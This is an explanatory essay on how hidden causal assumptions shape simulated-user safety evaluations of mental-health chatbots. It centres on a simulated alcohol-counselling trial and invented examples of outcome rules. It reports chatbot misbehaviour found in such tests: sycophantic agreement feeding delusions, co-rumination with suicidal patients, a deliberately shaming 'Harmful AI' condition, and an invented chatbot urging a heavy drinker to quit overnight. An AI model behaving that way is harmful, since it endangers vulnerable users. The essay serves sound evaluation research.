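# Causal assumptions in simulated-user safety evaluations: how they shape the findings and how to test them

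## What simulated-user evaluations are and where their causal theories come from

A simulated-user evaluation is a safety test in which a computer program plays the person talking to an AI system. The program, called the *simulated user*, is now usually a large language model working from a description of a character, such as a fifty-year-old man who drinks too much or a teenager who has stopped seeing her friends. The simulated user exchanges messages with the AI being evaluated, called the *system under test*, sometimes over many simulated weeks. Some evaluators report only what the system under test wrote, while others also report what happened to the simulated user, who may have relapsed, dropped out of treatment or died by suicide.

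A simulated relapse results from both the messages sent by the system under test and the simulator's assumptions about what such messages do to a person. An evaluation's *causal theory* is the full set of its assumptions about what in a conversation changes the user and what those changes lead to. A *link* is a single assumed cause and effect within that theory, such as hopelessness raising the risk of suicide. Any evaluation that reports outcomes has a causal theory, even if no one wrote it down.

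### Why evaluators simulate people

The direct way to find out whether a chatbot harms vulnerable people would be to randomly assign some of them to use it, keep the others from using it, and compare the harm in the two groups. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) calls a controlled experiment the gold standard but rules it out as unethical. *TherapyGym* (2026), a project that tests and trains therapy chatbots, adds the practical obstacles: managing the risk, obtaining consent, and repeatedly exposing patients to models that are not yet good enough. *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* (Steenstra and Bickmore, 2025) observes that clinical trials are slow and hard to justify as the first safety check on an unproven system.

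A cheaper test, which puts nobody at risk, is to send a chatbot one message from an imaginary suicidal person and grade the reply. This catches a plainly dangerous answer but misses harm that builds up over many messages. Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of nineteen people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. In their statistical model, a delusional message from the user had a strong, brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's delusional messages had a weaker effect on the user that took longer to fade. When such messages come close together, their effects add up. The sample is small, most of it seems to come from a support group for people who felt harmed, and the timing of messages does not prove that one caused another. Still, the study is reason enough to doubt that a single reply can represent a long conversation.

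Professionals can also play the patient themselves, over as many messages as they like. But as Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, the conversation does not really affect the role-player, who therefore cannot drop out of treatment or relapse because of it. Some of the worst harms appear only after a session has ended. A simulation can include the following week, in which the simulated user may get worse, but someone or something has to supply the session's effect on that week, which introduces a causal theory.

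### From hand-written rules to language models

Researchers were simulating people long before chatbots existed. In *agent-based modelling*, a researcher represents each individual as an "agent", gives it rules for responding to its surroundings and to other agents, and observes the resulting pattern. The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation from the early 1970s. Households from two groups occupy a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even when every household would accept being in a local minority, the groups end up in separate blocks.

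Schelling's result follows from the rule he chose. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, note that his model made segregation look like the natural product of mutual dislike and left out structural racism, white flight and redlining (the refusal of loans and services to certain neighbourhoods). They add that an agent-based model offers a sufficient explanation but never a necessary one. Schelling's rule is enough to divide a city, but other rules could divide it too, and nobody can tell from the model which rule divided a real city such as Chicago.

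For decades, modellers wrote their agents' rules by hand, as if-then statements or equations. Critics complained that real people are not so simple, and that the rules often reflected little more than the modeller's hunches. Using language models addresses the first complaint. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, say the advantages of such agents include being able to converse and to react to a situation without explicit instructions for it. This matters a great deal for testing chatbots, because a hand-written rule about stress cannot interpret a counsellor's reply. The second complaint remains. Larooij and Törnberg found that studies using language-model agents still did little *validation*, which means checking a simulator against the part of the world it is meant to represent.

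### The parts of an evaluation

Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, published every rule and constant of their simulator, so it is a good one to examine in detail. Twenty simulated students chat, quarrel and make up over up to fifty days. When their stress is high, they may confide in a classmate, keep the worry to themselves, or consult a chatbot.

The *character description* comes first and fixes who the simulated user is at the start. In the classroom example, it is a handful of random starting numbers for each student. Other evaluators write much more. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) derives 3,096 patient profiles from 516 published psychotherapy cases. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts with 18 reported cases of people harmed after using chatbots and varies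 age, gender, income and circumstances to produce 2,160 scenarios.

In the classroom evaluation, the system under test is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given one of six sets of instructions that range from affirming everything the student writes to blaming the student for everything. In other evaluations, it may be a commercial product that the evaluators can observe only from outside.

A *state variable* is a quantity the simulator tracks to describe the simulated user. Each student in the classroom has five main ones (stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and AI dependence), each measured from 0 to 1. Other evaluators use a scale from 1 to 5 or the total score on a clinical questionnaire. A variable's name is a poor guide to what it does. For example, "AI dependence" in the classroom is mainly the probability that a stressed student turns to the chatbot. A simulator with no variable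 for sleep cannot detect harm caused by lost sleep.

The *update rule* changes the state variables after each message, day or week. Most of the classroom's rule is plain arithmetic. Every school morning adds 0.02 to a student's stress, confiding in a friend subtracts 0.12, and bottling up a worry adds 0.05. Tamai and Dan set no fixed amount for consulting the chatbot, since the effect should depend on its reply. Instead, a second call to Gemini receives the student's message and the chatbot's reply, and returns five amounts to add to the student's state. A one-sentence standing instruction tells Gemini to output these changes as a "psychological-analysis AI". Tamai and Dan write that this evaluator serves the same function as the fixed rule table in a conventional agent-based model, and that the changes it produces are *assumed*.

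The *outcome rule* determines whether an event such as relapse or suicide occurs. Under one such rule, a student whose happiness is 0 at night stops attending school and never returns. A language model can also determine the outcome, as in the simulated trial of AI counsellors by Steenstra and colleagues, where a model narrates the patient's week and selects any adverse events from a list.

The last component is the language model that scores transcripts. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label each chatbot reply according to whether it worsened the user's situation, improved it or made no difference. This kind of scorer is easily confused with the classroom's evaluator, because both are language models that judge a piece of conversation. However, only the evaluator changes the simulated user, who then behaves differently the next day.

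Few evaluations have every part. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wrote all the user's messages in advance, following clinical staging models, which describe how a disorder progresses from early signs to an acute crisis. Their simulated user therefore deteriorates however good the chatbot's replies are. In one scenario, a small child goes from chatting about her puppy to threatening to smash her iPad. When the scorer marks a reply as worsening the situation, the label is a judgement of the reply and not a measurement of its effect on the child, because her next message was already written.

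### Three places where a causal theory can sit

Consider the link from hopelessness to suicide, and three ways, all invented here for illustration, of building it into a simulator.

The first is an equation in the code. A designer tracks hopelessness, *h*, from 1 to 5, and sets the probability of a suicide attempt in any week at

*p* = 0.01 × (*h* − 1).

A patient at 1 never makes an attempt, and a patient at 5 has a 4 per cent chance of making one each week. Anyone who opens the file can see the link, its strength, and what it leaves out, such as access to a weapon or a sister who phones. The classroom's arithmetic is also an explicit rule, and so is the simulated user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a formula for revising beliefs by the rules of probability. That user starts undecided between two hypotheses and updates its beliefs over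 100 rounds of conversation. The paper simulates 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy (the chatbot's tendency to agree with the user).

A prompt can also state the causal link in words. For example, a character description might include the sentence "When you feel that nothing will ever get better, you start to think about ending your life." This states the link but not its strength. The language model playing the character determines how hopeless the character must feel before these thoughts start, how soon they follow and how often they occur. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses prompts that combine a fixed core belief, such as being in a deep relationship with the chatbot, with separate instructions for each level of distress. For that belief, the instructions at the mild level have the user describe choosing the chatbot over human contact, and the sample line is about ignoring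 a friend's call. If the simulated user then ignores a friend, the prompt is enough to explain it, so the behavior alone doesn't show that the chatbot was responsible.

In the third case, nobody writes the link. The prompt reads: "You are Dana, 34. You lost your job in March and feel hopeless. Describe your week, and choose from this list anything that happened." The list includes a suicide attempt. The prompt doesn't connect the attempt with hopelessness, but the language model learned from a lot of text in which hopeless people try to kill themselves, so it may well choose the attempt more often for this Dana than for a cheerful one. Because the link isn't written in the code or the prompt, the only way to learn how strong it is, or whether it exists, is to run Dana's week many times while varying her hopelessness.

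*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) relies on a theory of this third kind. GPT-4o plays simulated patients who chat with popular Character.AI characters, such as the Joker. The patients fill in clinical questionnaires on depression, delusion or psychosis before and after the chat, and can refer to the chat history the second time. Mental state deteriorated in more than 34.4 per cent of the simulations. GPT-4o determined how the chats affected the questionnaire scores, since no rule in the set-up specified this.

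Mehta and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that conversational benchmarks with simulated users "rely on implicit theories of user behavior", while some newer ones put explicit theories into the prompt. In practice, an evaluation can take its causal theories from more than one source. In the classroom simulation, arithmetic determines friendships and a language model determines the chatbot's effect.

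An evaluation can state its causal theory explicitly even when much of that theory comes from a language model's training. Li and colleagues, unusually, give each simulated patient an explicit map of causes, with arrows running, for example, from anxiety to difficulty concentrating. But the model that draws these maps learned to do so from examples generated by GPT-5, and a smaller version of GPT-5 judged whether its arrows were plausible. Steenstra and Bickmore instead drew their list of risk factors, which includes hopelessness, from the psychotherapy literature, interviews with eleven clinical and legal experts, and the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. These are better sources, but an expert's opinion that hopelessness matters does not establish how much one discouraging reply should raise it.

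### What a finding is about

A theory's *parameters* are the numbers in it, such as the 0.01 in the invented equation. Its *structure* is which variables and links it contains and how they combine, whatever their numbers. For example, a theory in which hopelessness leads to suicide only in people who also feel they are a burden has a different structure from the equation, even if both predict the same number of deaths.

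The other distinction is between two kinds of result. A *behaviour finding* is about what the system under test said or did, for example that the scorer used by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues judged about 37 per cent of the replies it classified to be harmful. An *outcome finding* is about what then happened to the simulated user, for example the deterioration that Qiu and colleagues report. Behaviour findings still depend on the simulator, because the simulated user's messages determine what the chatbot has to answer, and on the scorer, which can be wrong. But outcome findings also depend on the causal theory being at least roughly right, whereas a reply that romanticises death is bad whatever the true causes of suicide are.

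An outcome finding can reflect the simulator's rules as well as the AI's behavior, as the classroom simulation shows. After fifty days, self-reliance was lower with the affirming chatbot than with no AI in all ten simulated classrooms, by an average of 0.48. Some of that gap reflects the evaluator's assessment of the chatbot's replies. But the rules also raise a stressed student's self-reliance for confiding in a friend, making up after a quarrel, or even bottling up the worry. A student who consults the chatbot instead misses that gain, whatever the chatbot replies. When Tamai and Dan set the gain for bottling up to zero, self-reliance in one of the classrooms without AI ended at 0.67 instead of 0.78.

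## A simulated trial of AI counsellors and the theory written into it

In February 2026, Steenstra and colleagues published the results of a simulated clinical trial in which language models played all the patients. The patients had alcohol use disorder, meaning they could not control their drinking despite the harm it did. They had up to four weekly sessions with an AI counsellor or a self-help booklet, and after each session the simulator generated the events of the following week. Some patients relapsed during these weeks, many gave up on counselling, and a few died by suicide.

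The trial is worth examining closely because its designers describe the simulator in detail, including which psychological states underlie which harms. They chose to study alcohol partly because of its importance to public health and partly because one treatment for problem drinking, motivational interviewing, has an established scoring manual. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor asks questions and reflects the answers back so that patients voice their own reasons for drinking less.

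### The patients and the counsellors

The patient characters are based on a large American survey. Moss, Chen and Yi had sorted 1,484 respondents with alcohol dependence into five types: young adults with few other disorders (31.5 per cent), young people with antisocial traits (21.1), people with stable lives who began drinking late (19.4), people with a family history of drinking and mood disorders (18.8), and chronic, severe cases (9.2). Steenstra and colleagues wrote three characters of each type: one who sees no need to change, one who is thinking about it, and one who has started. Each of the fifteen characters has an age, an occupation, a history of drinking and treatment, any other diagnoses, and a starting value for every state variable.

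Characters of the more common types met each counsellor more often. Every young adult went through the trial three times per counsellor, every chronic and severe case once, and everyone else twice. Each counsellor's thirty patients were therefore fifteen characters, most of them repeated. Repeating them is useful because language models generate text partly at random, so the same character may stay sober in one run and relapse in the next.

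The trial had six conditions. "ChatGPT Basic" was OpenAI's GPT-5 with instructions only about reply length. "ChatGPT MI" was the same model with a detailed prompt for motivational interviewing and crisis handling, and "Gemini MI" was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same prompt. "Psychologist" was a Character.AI character with more than 91 million conversations. The other two conditions were controls. For one, the researchers divided a US government booklet, *Rethinking Drinking*, into session-sized pieces and had the patient produce private thoughts about each piece instead of replies. For the other, "Harmful AI", they instructed a Gemini model to shame the patient and never show empathy. All these models date from 2025, so the results describe an older generation of chatbots.

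Each session allowed up to 48 messages from either side. The 180 pairings could have had four sessions each, or 720 in total, but only 369 took place because patients who dropped out or died had no further sessions.

### One turn of the conversation

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the patients. At every turn it updates ten state variables on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Five concern thinking and coping: hopelessness; negative core beliefs, such as "I am worthless"; preoccupation with drinking; self-efficacy, the patient's belief that they can abstain; and distress tolerance, the capacity to bear bad feelings without acting on impulse. Three more are craving, motivation and ambivalence about change. The last two are perceived burdensomeness, the sense that one's existence is a liability to others, and thwarted belongingness, the sense of being cut off from them.

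A high score is good for self-efficacy, distress tolerance and motivation, and bad for most of the others. A high score for ambivalence could be good or bad, because a patient who used to see no problem with their drinking and is now torn about it has become more ambivalent but has also made progress.

Gemini works through five steps to turn the counsellor's message into the patient's reply. In the designers' example, the patient believes he is beyond help and the counsellor suggests giving up alcohol completely. In the first step, *appraisal*, Gemini interprets the suggestion in the light of the patient's beliefs, desires and intentions and the conversation so far, and concludes that he would see it as an impossible demand that sets him up to fail. In the second, the *state update*, his hopelessness rises from 4 to 5. In the third, *belief formation*, Gemini writes a sentence explaining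 the change, to the effect that the counsellor ignored his struggle. In the fourth, *emotion regulation*, Gemini picks a goal, here staying in control, and a way of coping, here intellectualising to distance himself. Other ways of coping on the list include changing the subject, distraction, rumination and venting. Finally, Gemini writes the reply, which begins "Easier said than done".

Gemini writes the explanation in the logs after it has raised the score, so the explanation is weak evidence about what raised it. Steenstra and colleagues describe no rule for how much a dismissive remark should add to hopelessness, and Gemini sets the amount afresh each time.

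An earlier simulator from the same group suggests how such judgements can go wrong. *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) describes SimPatient, a simulated patient for training human counsellors. SimPatient had only four state variables, scored from 1 to 10: control, self-efficacy, awareness, and reward, meaning how strongly alcohol triggers cravings. A separate copy of GPT-4o rescored them after each exchange and gave its reasons.

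In a sample log, a trainee greets the patient and then asks three ordinary, friendly questions about drinking. The patient's control score falls from 6 to 3 over these questions and self-efficacy from 9 to 6, though the trainee has done nothing obviously wrong. The patient has admitted to drinking more than intended, and GPT-4o treats the admission of an old problem as a fresh loss of control. It lowers the control score twice for the same admission, from 5 to 4 and then, an exchange later, from 4 to 3. A safety test with this link would penalise any counsellor who got patients to talk openly about their problems.

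The 2026 trial usefully differs in that Gemini sets the scores before it writes the patient's reply, so an admission in that reply cannot lower the scores for the same turn. The admission can still lower them on the next turn, because Gemini also appraises the conversation so far.

### The week between sessions

The simulated week also goes back to SimPatient. One of the counsellors interviewed during its design suggested that the patient might go on a bender between sessions, as a "curve ball" for the trainee. The team then added a language model to invent such events, for example a relapse at a party. The trial's outcome findings now come from this feature, which was originally meant for teaching.

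After each session, a language model receives the character description, the patient's end-of-session scores, the transcripts of all sessions so far, and a record of previous events. It writes a journal entry for the week in the patient's voice and updates the ten state variables accordingly. It also selects plausible adverse events, or none, from ten categories: death by suicide, suicide attempt, suicidal thoughts, self-injury without suicidal intent, relapse or heavier drinking, alcohol-seeking, neglect of duties at work or home, dropout from treatment, shame, and worsening relationships.

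For each event, the model then outputs how far the patient blames the counsellor, the treatment in general, himself or outside circumstances. These attributions affect the results because Steenstra and colleagues define their main count as "all negative life events attributed to therapy". A language model therefore determines both whether a relapse happened and what was to blame for it. Clinicians and students who read samples found these weeks believable, but that does not show that the model's explanations match the reasons people drink.

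### What happened to the patients

All thirty patients in the Harmful AI condition dropped out after one session, which the researchers take as a sign that their measures can detect bad care. In the comparison of the other five conditions below, a "breakdown" is a moment in a session when a patient loses touch with reality or dissociates severely. The recovery score comes from a questionnaire that a language model fills in as the patient before each session.

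| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Suicides | Breakdowns | Recovery score over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Basic | 217 | 3 | 7 | Rose |
| Gemini MI | 262 | 1 | 2 | Rose |
| Character.AI | 268 | 4 | 13 | No clear trend |
| ChatGPT MI | 362 | 1 | 12 | No clear trend |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 | Fell |

The rate of adverse outcomes is high even without the Harmful AI condition, which accounts for 30 of the 369 sessions. The other conditions produced 1,598 adverse outcomes in 339 simulated weeks, or nearly five a week. Thirteen of the 150 pairings ended in suicide within a simulated month. Without a human counsellor for comparison, it is hard to say whether bad counselling caused these outcomes or the simulator would produce them for people with alcohol problems regardless of the counselling. Several of the nine professionals who tried the trial's results dashboard raised the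 same problem, and one wondered whether high rates of harm might be "true of all counselors".

Steenstra and colleagues call ChatGPT Basic the safest model overall. They were surprised that the motivational-interviewing prompt seemed to make outcomes worse. GPT-5's patients had 362 adverse outcomes with the prompt and 217 without it. They suggest that a model told to act as a therapist puts that role ahead of its general safety training, and so loses some of the caution that protects ordinary users.

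That may be right, but the trial does not test it. The trial never ran Gemini without the prompt, so nobody can tell whether the prompt does harm in general or only when used with GPT-5. The totals also depend on how many weeks a counsellor's patients stayed in treatment.

The comparison between Gemini MI and ChatGPT MI has a similar difficulty. The two used the same prompt but had 262 and 362 adverse outcomes, respectively. Steenstra and colleagues attribute the difference to the underlying model. However, they list among their method's limitations that language models may interact more smoothly with models of the same kind, and a Gemini model also plays the patients in this trial. Patients played by another company's model might have fared better with ChatGPT than with Gemini.

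The counsellors rank differently by number of suicides. ChatGPT Basic had the fewest adverse outcomes but three suicides, while ChatGPT MI had the most adverse outcomes of any AI counsellor but only one suicide. Steenstra and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in suicides, but they think the raw numbers are a reason to question using ChatGPT Basic, Character.AI or the booklet with people at high risk.

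The numbers are too small for that. Character.AI and Gemini MI, for example, had five suicides between them, split four to one. Five tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly three times in eight.

The researchers also read the transcripts of the breakdowns, which provide a different kind of evidence. In the Character.AI sessions, they found that the chatbot adopted patients' bleak metaphors about themselves and elaborated on them turn after turn, where a therapist would have challenged them. They call this *co-rumination*. After one such session, the simulated patient died by suicide, and Steenstra and colleagues conclude that the chatbot contributed directly to the death.

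The co-rumination is a behaviour finding. Steenstra and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a chatbot that co-ruminates with a simulated patient could do the same with a real one, regardless of how realistic the simulation is. The suicide is an outcome finding. A language model read the transcript and selected that event for the following week.

### How to write out a causal theory

Working backwards from the outcome is the most reliable way to reconstruct a causal theory from a paper, its prompts and its code.

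In this trial, the language model that simulates the week generates any suicide. It receives the character description, the scores at the end of the session, the latest transcript, the earlier transcripts and the previous events. Each of these inputs can influence whether a suicide occurs, even if the designers didn't intend it to.

The paper's table of harms leaves out one of the two routes to suicide that a complete account of the theory needs. The table connects suicide only with state variables, so the counsellor's words are meant to affect suicide through the patient's hopelessness. But the model also reads the transcript, so a very cruel session could lead it to select a suicide attempt even for a patient whose hopelessness is only 2.

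The next step is to ask the same question of each state variable. Hopelessness, for example, has a starting value that the designers set for each character, and it changes at every turn of a session and again during the simulated week. Each of these is recorded as a link.

The paper, the prompts and the code are worth reading separately. A paper describes the theory that the designers intended. The prompts contain what they told the language model. Causal assumptions can appear there in sentences with "because", "leads to" or "more likely", in the wording of any list of events, and in any hint about how often events should happen. The code shows what the program did with the model's answers, and may include a threshold, a random draw, or a line that discards a suicide if hopelessness is below 4. Where the three differ, the prompts and code that produced the published results take precedence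 over the paper.

Steenstra and colleagues have put their prompts and code in a public repository. An auditor should open the prompt for adverse events first, because the paper doesn't make clear how much of its table of harms the prompt includes. The model selects events from the ten categories in that table, which also lists "Predictive Constructs" for each event. For death by suicide, these are hopelessness, burdensomeness and belongingness. If the prompt includes the constructs, the designers have written the link from hopelessness to suicide into it. If it includes only the names and definitions of the events, the link depends on what the language model learned in training.

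The paper by Steenstra and colleagues describes no equation, weight or threshold in either case, and no formula that turns the table's three scores into a probability of suicide. Either code enforces the link between the scores and suicide, or a language model judges it. One way to tell is to check whether a patient who scores 1 on all three variables could still die by suicide in the simulation. Code enforces the link if it makes that outcome impossible, whereas the model is judging the link if nothing else prevents the outcome.

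The paper also describes the link between the state variables and adverse outcomes inconsistently. It says each outcome is "causally linked" to changes in these variables, but labels the same variables predictive in a column heading and describes the connection as theoretical elsewhere. These are different claims. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent one. Likewise, if burdensomeness only predicts suicide, a chatbot that lowers it does not necessarily prevent any deaths.

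The last step is to record the evidence that the designers cite for each link, separately from evidence about the variables it connects. A questionnaire that measures hopelessness well does not establish how much hopelessness contributes to suicide.

### The links in the trial

The table below applies this procedure to the trial as Steenstra and colleagues describe it. The fourth column includes only evidence cited for the link itself. The list of harms as a whole has a broader basis in expert interviews and clinical checklists of therapy's side effects.

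| Source | Target | Where it is written | Evidence cited for the link | Code or language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of drinker and readiness to change | Starting values of the ten state variables | Character descriptions | National survey and ten further studies | Fixed in advance by the designers |
| Counsellor's message, in light of the patient's beliefs | All ten state variables | Account of the five steps | General theories of appraisal and emotion | Language model |
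| State variables and coping tactic | Patient's reply | Account of the five steps | The same theories | Language model |
| Events of the simulated week | All ten state variables | Account of the week | None | Language model |
| Hopelessness, burdensomeness, lack of belonging | Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempt, death by suicide | Table of harms | None | Language model |
| Negative core beliefs, hopelessness, low distress tolerance | Self-injury without suicidal intent | Table of harms | None | Language model |
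| Preoccupation with drinking, craving | Relapse or heavier drinking, alcohol-seeking | Table of harms | A guide to the DSM-5, cited for including these events | Language model |
| Hopelessness, ambivalence, low motivation, low self-efficacy | Dropout | Table of harms | None | Language model |
| Hopelessness | Neglect of duties | Table of harms | None | Language model |
| Negative core beliefs | Shame | Table of harms | None | Language model |
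| Negative core beliefs, hopelessness, lack of belonging | Worsening relationships | Table of harms | None | Language model |
| Character description, transcripts, previous events | Any adverse outcome | List of what the model receives | None | Language model |
| Dropout or death by suicide | No further sessions | Trial protocol | None | Fixed rule |

Most of the research that Steenstra and colleagues cite supports the first row, which covers who the patients are at the start. They defined these patients carefully, drawing on a survey and ten other studies. They cite much less for how a counsellor's words affect those patients, and nothing specific for how a state of mind leads to a death, though a finding about outcomes depends on all of these.

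Even the direction of some links requires some interpretation. The original table lists low motivation and low self-efficacy as predictors of dropout, but it gives no direction for "Belongingness" as a predictor of suicide. Since the state variable is thwarted belongingness, a high score presumably raises the risk. Someone who rebuilt the simulator from the table alone could easily reverse this link and produce patients whose suicide risk rises as they feel more connected to others.

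Hopelessness is a source for seven of the ten harms. If Gemini tends to raise it too readily, for example whenever a patient talks frankly about a bad week, the same error can increase suicide attempts, self-injury, dropout, neglected duties and broken relationships together. The total will then look like broad agreement among many measures.

The written theory gives suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and death by suicide exactly the same causes, so nothing in it determines which of these a patient will experience. Yet far more people think about suicide than die by it, so the difference in the simulation must come from what the language model generates as a plausible story.

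How the three sources combine is also open. Suppose one patient scores 5 for hopelessness and 1 each for burdensomeness and lack of belonging, while a second scores 3 for all three. If the scores add up, the second patient is in more danger, with 9 points against 7. If one extreme score is enough, the first patient is in more danger. If all three must be high, neither is at much risk. The table of harms is compatible with all three structures, but the choice between them affects whether a counsellor who relieves loneliness but not hopelessness looks valuable or useless.

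There is also little basis for judging the sizes of the effects. In their earlier risk taxonomy, Steenstra and Bickmore proposed treating a change of more than one point on a ten-point scale as a possible sign of danger, and left thresholds based on data to future work. The trial uses a five-point scale, on which the smallest possible change is a quarter of the range. Steenstra and colleagues set no threshold on this scale because a temporary rise in distress can be part of good therapy. They leave the interpretation to whoever looks at the scores.

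### Links that are missing

Listing the links in a theory is not enough, because leaving a link out is also a causal assumption. Missing links are harder to spot than doubtful ones. Three places to look for them are the designers' earlier work, the background section of their paper, and the other known causes of the outcomes.

The most striking omission in a trial about alcohol is any written link between drinking and suicide. Craving and preoccupation lead to relapse, and hopelessness, burdensomeness and lack of belonging lead to suicide, but the two groups share no variable. Relapse is an outcome that affects nothing else. Intoxication is not a state variable, so the simulator has no score to distinguish a despairing patient who is drunk from one who is sober. Steenstra and Bickmore had suggested variables to add for people with substance problems. The trial adopted craving and ambivalence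 from their list, but not the amount used or the level of intoxication or withdrawal.

Relapse may still affect suicide in the simulation. The language model might write a week in which a patient drinks and becomes more hopeless, or an earlier relapse in the record of events might influence what it writes. But that link would come from the language model, whether Gemini or another, rather than from the theory, and it may be strong for one character and absent for the next. A researcher could not use this theory to find out whether a counsellor prevents suicides by preventing relapse.

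The simulation has no explicit rule for how the counsellor's handling of a crisis affects what happens next. When a patient expresses suicidal intent, an automated scorer checks whether the counsellor asks about it, tries to calm the situation, recommends the emergency services and calls for a human. The two counsellors with the motivational-interviewing prompt asked more often, as the prompt instructed. The table of harms contains nothing about crisis care, so whether asking makes a simulated patient safer depends on how the language model interprets the transcript. The same is true of several factors that experts raised in interviews for the risk taxonomy, such as access to means, protective factors and a history of trauma or abuse. A character description may mention them, but no state variable tracks them.

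The trial does not include dependence on the AI as a variable or an outcome. Yet Steenstra and colleagues mention dependency on therapy as a common adverse effect in their review of earlier research, and the risk taxonomy had included over-dependence, with "Neediness/Clinginess" as one of its indicators. A simulated patient can be harmed by leaving the counsellor, but the trial has no category for harm caused by continuing to see it. Patients also see their counsellor only once a week, so they cannot develop a habit of consulting it in the middle of the night.

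A lonely patient might come to prefer the chatbot to other people. The language model might record this as worsening relationships, or it might equally record that the patient feels less alone and lower the score for thwarted belongingness, which reduces the risk of suicide under the theory written into the simulation. In that case, because the patient keeps coming back and is not counted as a dropout, the results would show the patient's growing dependence on the chatbot as good care.

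## How an assumed mechanism can fix, hide or reverse a finding

In an invented example, a user starts with a score of 4 for hopelessness and 3 for isolation, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Over two sessions, chatbot A makes the user feel less hopeless but also persuades them to stop seeing friends, so hopelessness falls to 2 and isolation rises to 5. In a separate run, the same user spends two sessions with chatbot B, which doesn't reduce the hopelessness but gets the user to phone a brother and rejoin a choir. Hopelessness stays at 4 and isolation falls to 1.

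Which chatbot is safer depends on the outcome rule. The table applies four rules to the same scores.

| Outcome rule | At the start | After A | After B | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is hopelessness alone | 4 | 2 | 4 | A is safer |
| Risk is the sum of the two scores | 7 | 7 | 5 | B is safer |
| Risk is the higher of the two scores | 4 | 5 | 4 | A makes the user worse |
| Harm needs both scores at 4 or more | No harm | No harm | No harm | Neither does harm |

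The conversations are identical in every row, but an evaluator who uses the hopelessness rule will report that A halves the risk and B has no effect, while one who adds the scores will report that A has no effect and B helps. None of the four rules is unusual. The ranking can also depend on how the scores are weighted, since A and B tie if hopelessness counts exactly twice as much as isolation.

The rule in the bottom row hides a difference between the two chatbots. An evaluator who counts only harmful events would report that both are harmless, although A's user is now as isolated as the scale allows. Any rule with a threshold hides changes that don't reach it.

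A theory can also fix a finding in advance. Suppose the update rule adds a point to the simulated user's isolation score after every session, because time with a chatbot is time away from people. Every chatbot will then appear to isolate its users, even one that spends the session persuading them to go out. The evaluator may report this as a discovery about chatbots, when it follows from the update rule alone.

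### A harm with no variable

Suppose the user also drinks heavily, and a third chatbot, C, persuades them to stop that night. C is warm and encouraging, and it leaves the user with a hopelessness of 2 and an isolation of 1. It does at least as well as A and B under all four rules. But stopping suddenly after years of heavy drinking can cause seizures, some of them fatal. The simulator has no variable for drinking or withdrawal, so it records no harm and ranks the most dangerous chatbot first.

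A chatbot that did no harm and one whose harm the simulator could not represent both score zero, so the outcome results can't distinguish them. A doctor could tell them apart from the transcript, and would notice that C told a heavy drinker to stop overnight and never mentioned medical help. That finding is about the chatbot's behaviour, so it doesn't depend on the variable missing from the simulator.

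The alcohol trial run by Steenstra and colleagues has this gap. None of its ten adverse event categories covers withdrawal or any other medical emergency, and a patient who stopped drinking would have no relapse to record. The language model might still write a seizure into the patient's journal for the week, but there would be no suitable category to count it under.

### Contact that unites and contact that divides

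So far, the scores were given and only the outcome rule varied. The update rule can also reverse a finding. Researchers who simulate how people change each other's opinions have been comparing update rules for decades. In *Models of Social Influence*, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) sort most of these models into three classes by what happens when two people who disagree meet.

Represent an opinion as a number from 0 to 1, and let two people at 0.2 and 0.8 meet. In a model of *attraction*, each moves towards the other by a fixed fraction of the gap:

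new opinion = old opinion + rate × (other person's opinion − old opinion).

With a rate of 0.25, each person moves a quarter of the 0.6 gap, or 0.15, toward the other, so they end at 0.35 and 0.65. In a simple model of *repulsion*, each moves the same distance away from the other, and they end at 0.05 and 0.95. In a model of *bounded confidence*, people influence each other only if their opinions are close enough. If the limit is below 0.6, these two don't move.

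The results of the two rules differ more with further meetings. Attraction halves the gap between the pair at each meeting, while repulsion pushes them to 0 and 1, the ends of the scale, at the second meeting.

Flache and colleagues use a gentler form of repulsion, in which the rate itself depends on the gap:

rate = 0.25 × (1 − 2 × gap).

This is negative for gaps above 0.5 and positive for gaps below it, so people who disagree strongly move apart and people who disagree mildly move together. Our pair, with a gap of 0.6, moves to 0.17 and 0.83, while a pair at 0.3 and 0.7 moves to 0.32 and 0.68. The critical distance, here 0.5, determines whether a conversation moves two people together or apart, and Flache and colleagues knew of no research that had measured it.

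Suppose a simulated user is fairly sure, at 0.8, that the neighbours are spying on him. An honest chatbot argues from 0.2, while a sycophantic one agrees with him at 0.8. The effect of one exchange depends on the assumed mechanism, even though the honest chatbot's reply is the same each time. Under attraction, the honest chatbot brings him down to 0.65 and the sycophantic one leaves him at 0.8, so honesty looks safer. Under simple repulsion, the honest chatbot pushes him up to 0.95, and an evaluator would conclude that contradicting a delusion feeds it. Under bounded confidence, neither chatbot has any effect.

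The outcome for a whole population also depends on the assumed rule of influence. Under attraction, everyone ends up agreeing, provided that the network connects them all. Bounded confidence can produce several separate clusters, and repulsion can produce two camps at opposite extremes. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson saw that models kept ending in agreement while real communities did not, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to make a model produce a divided community.

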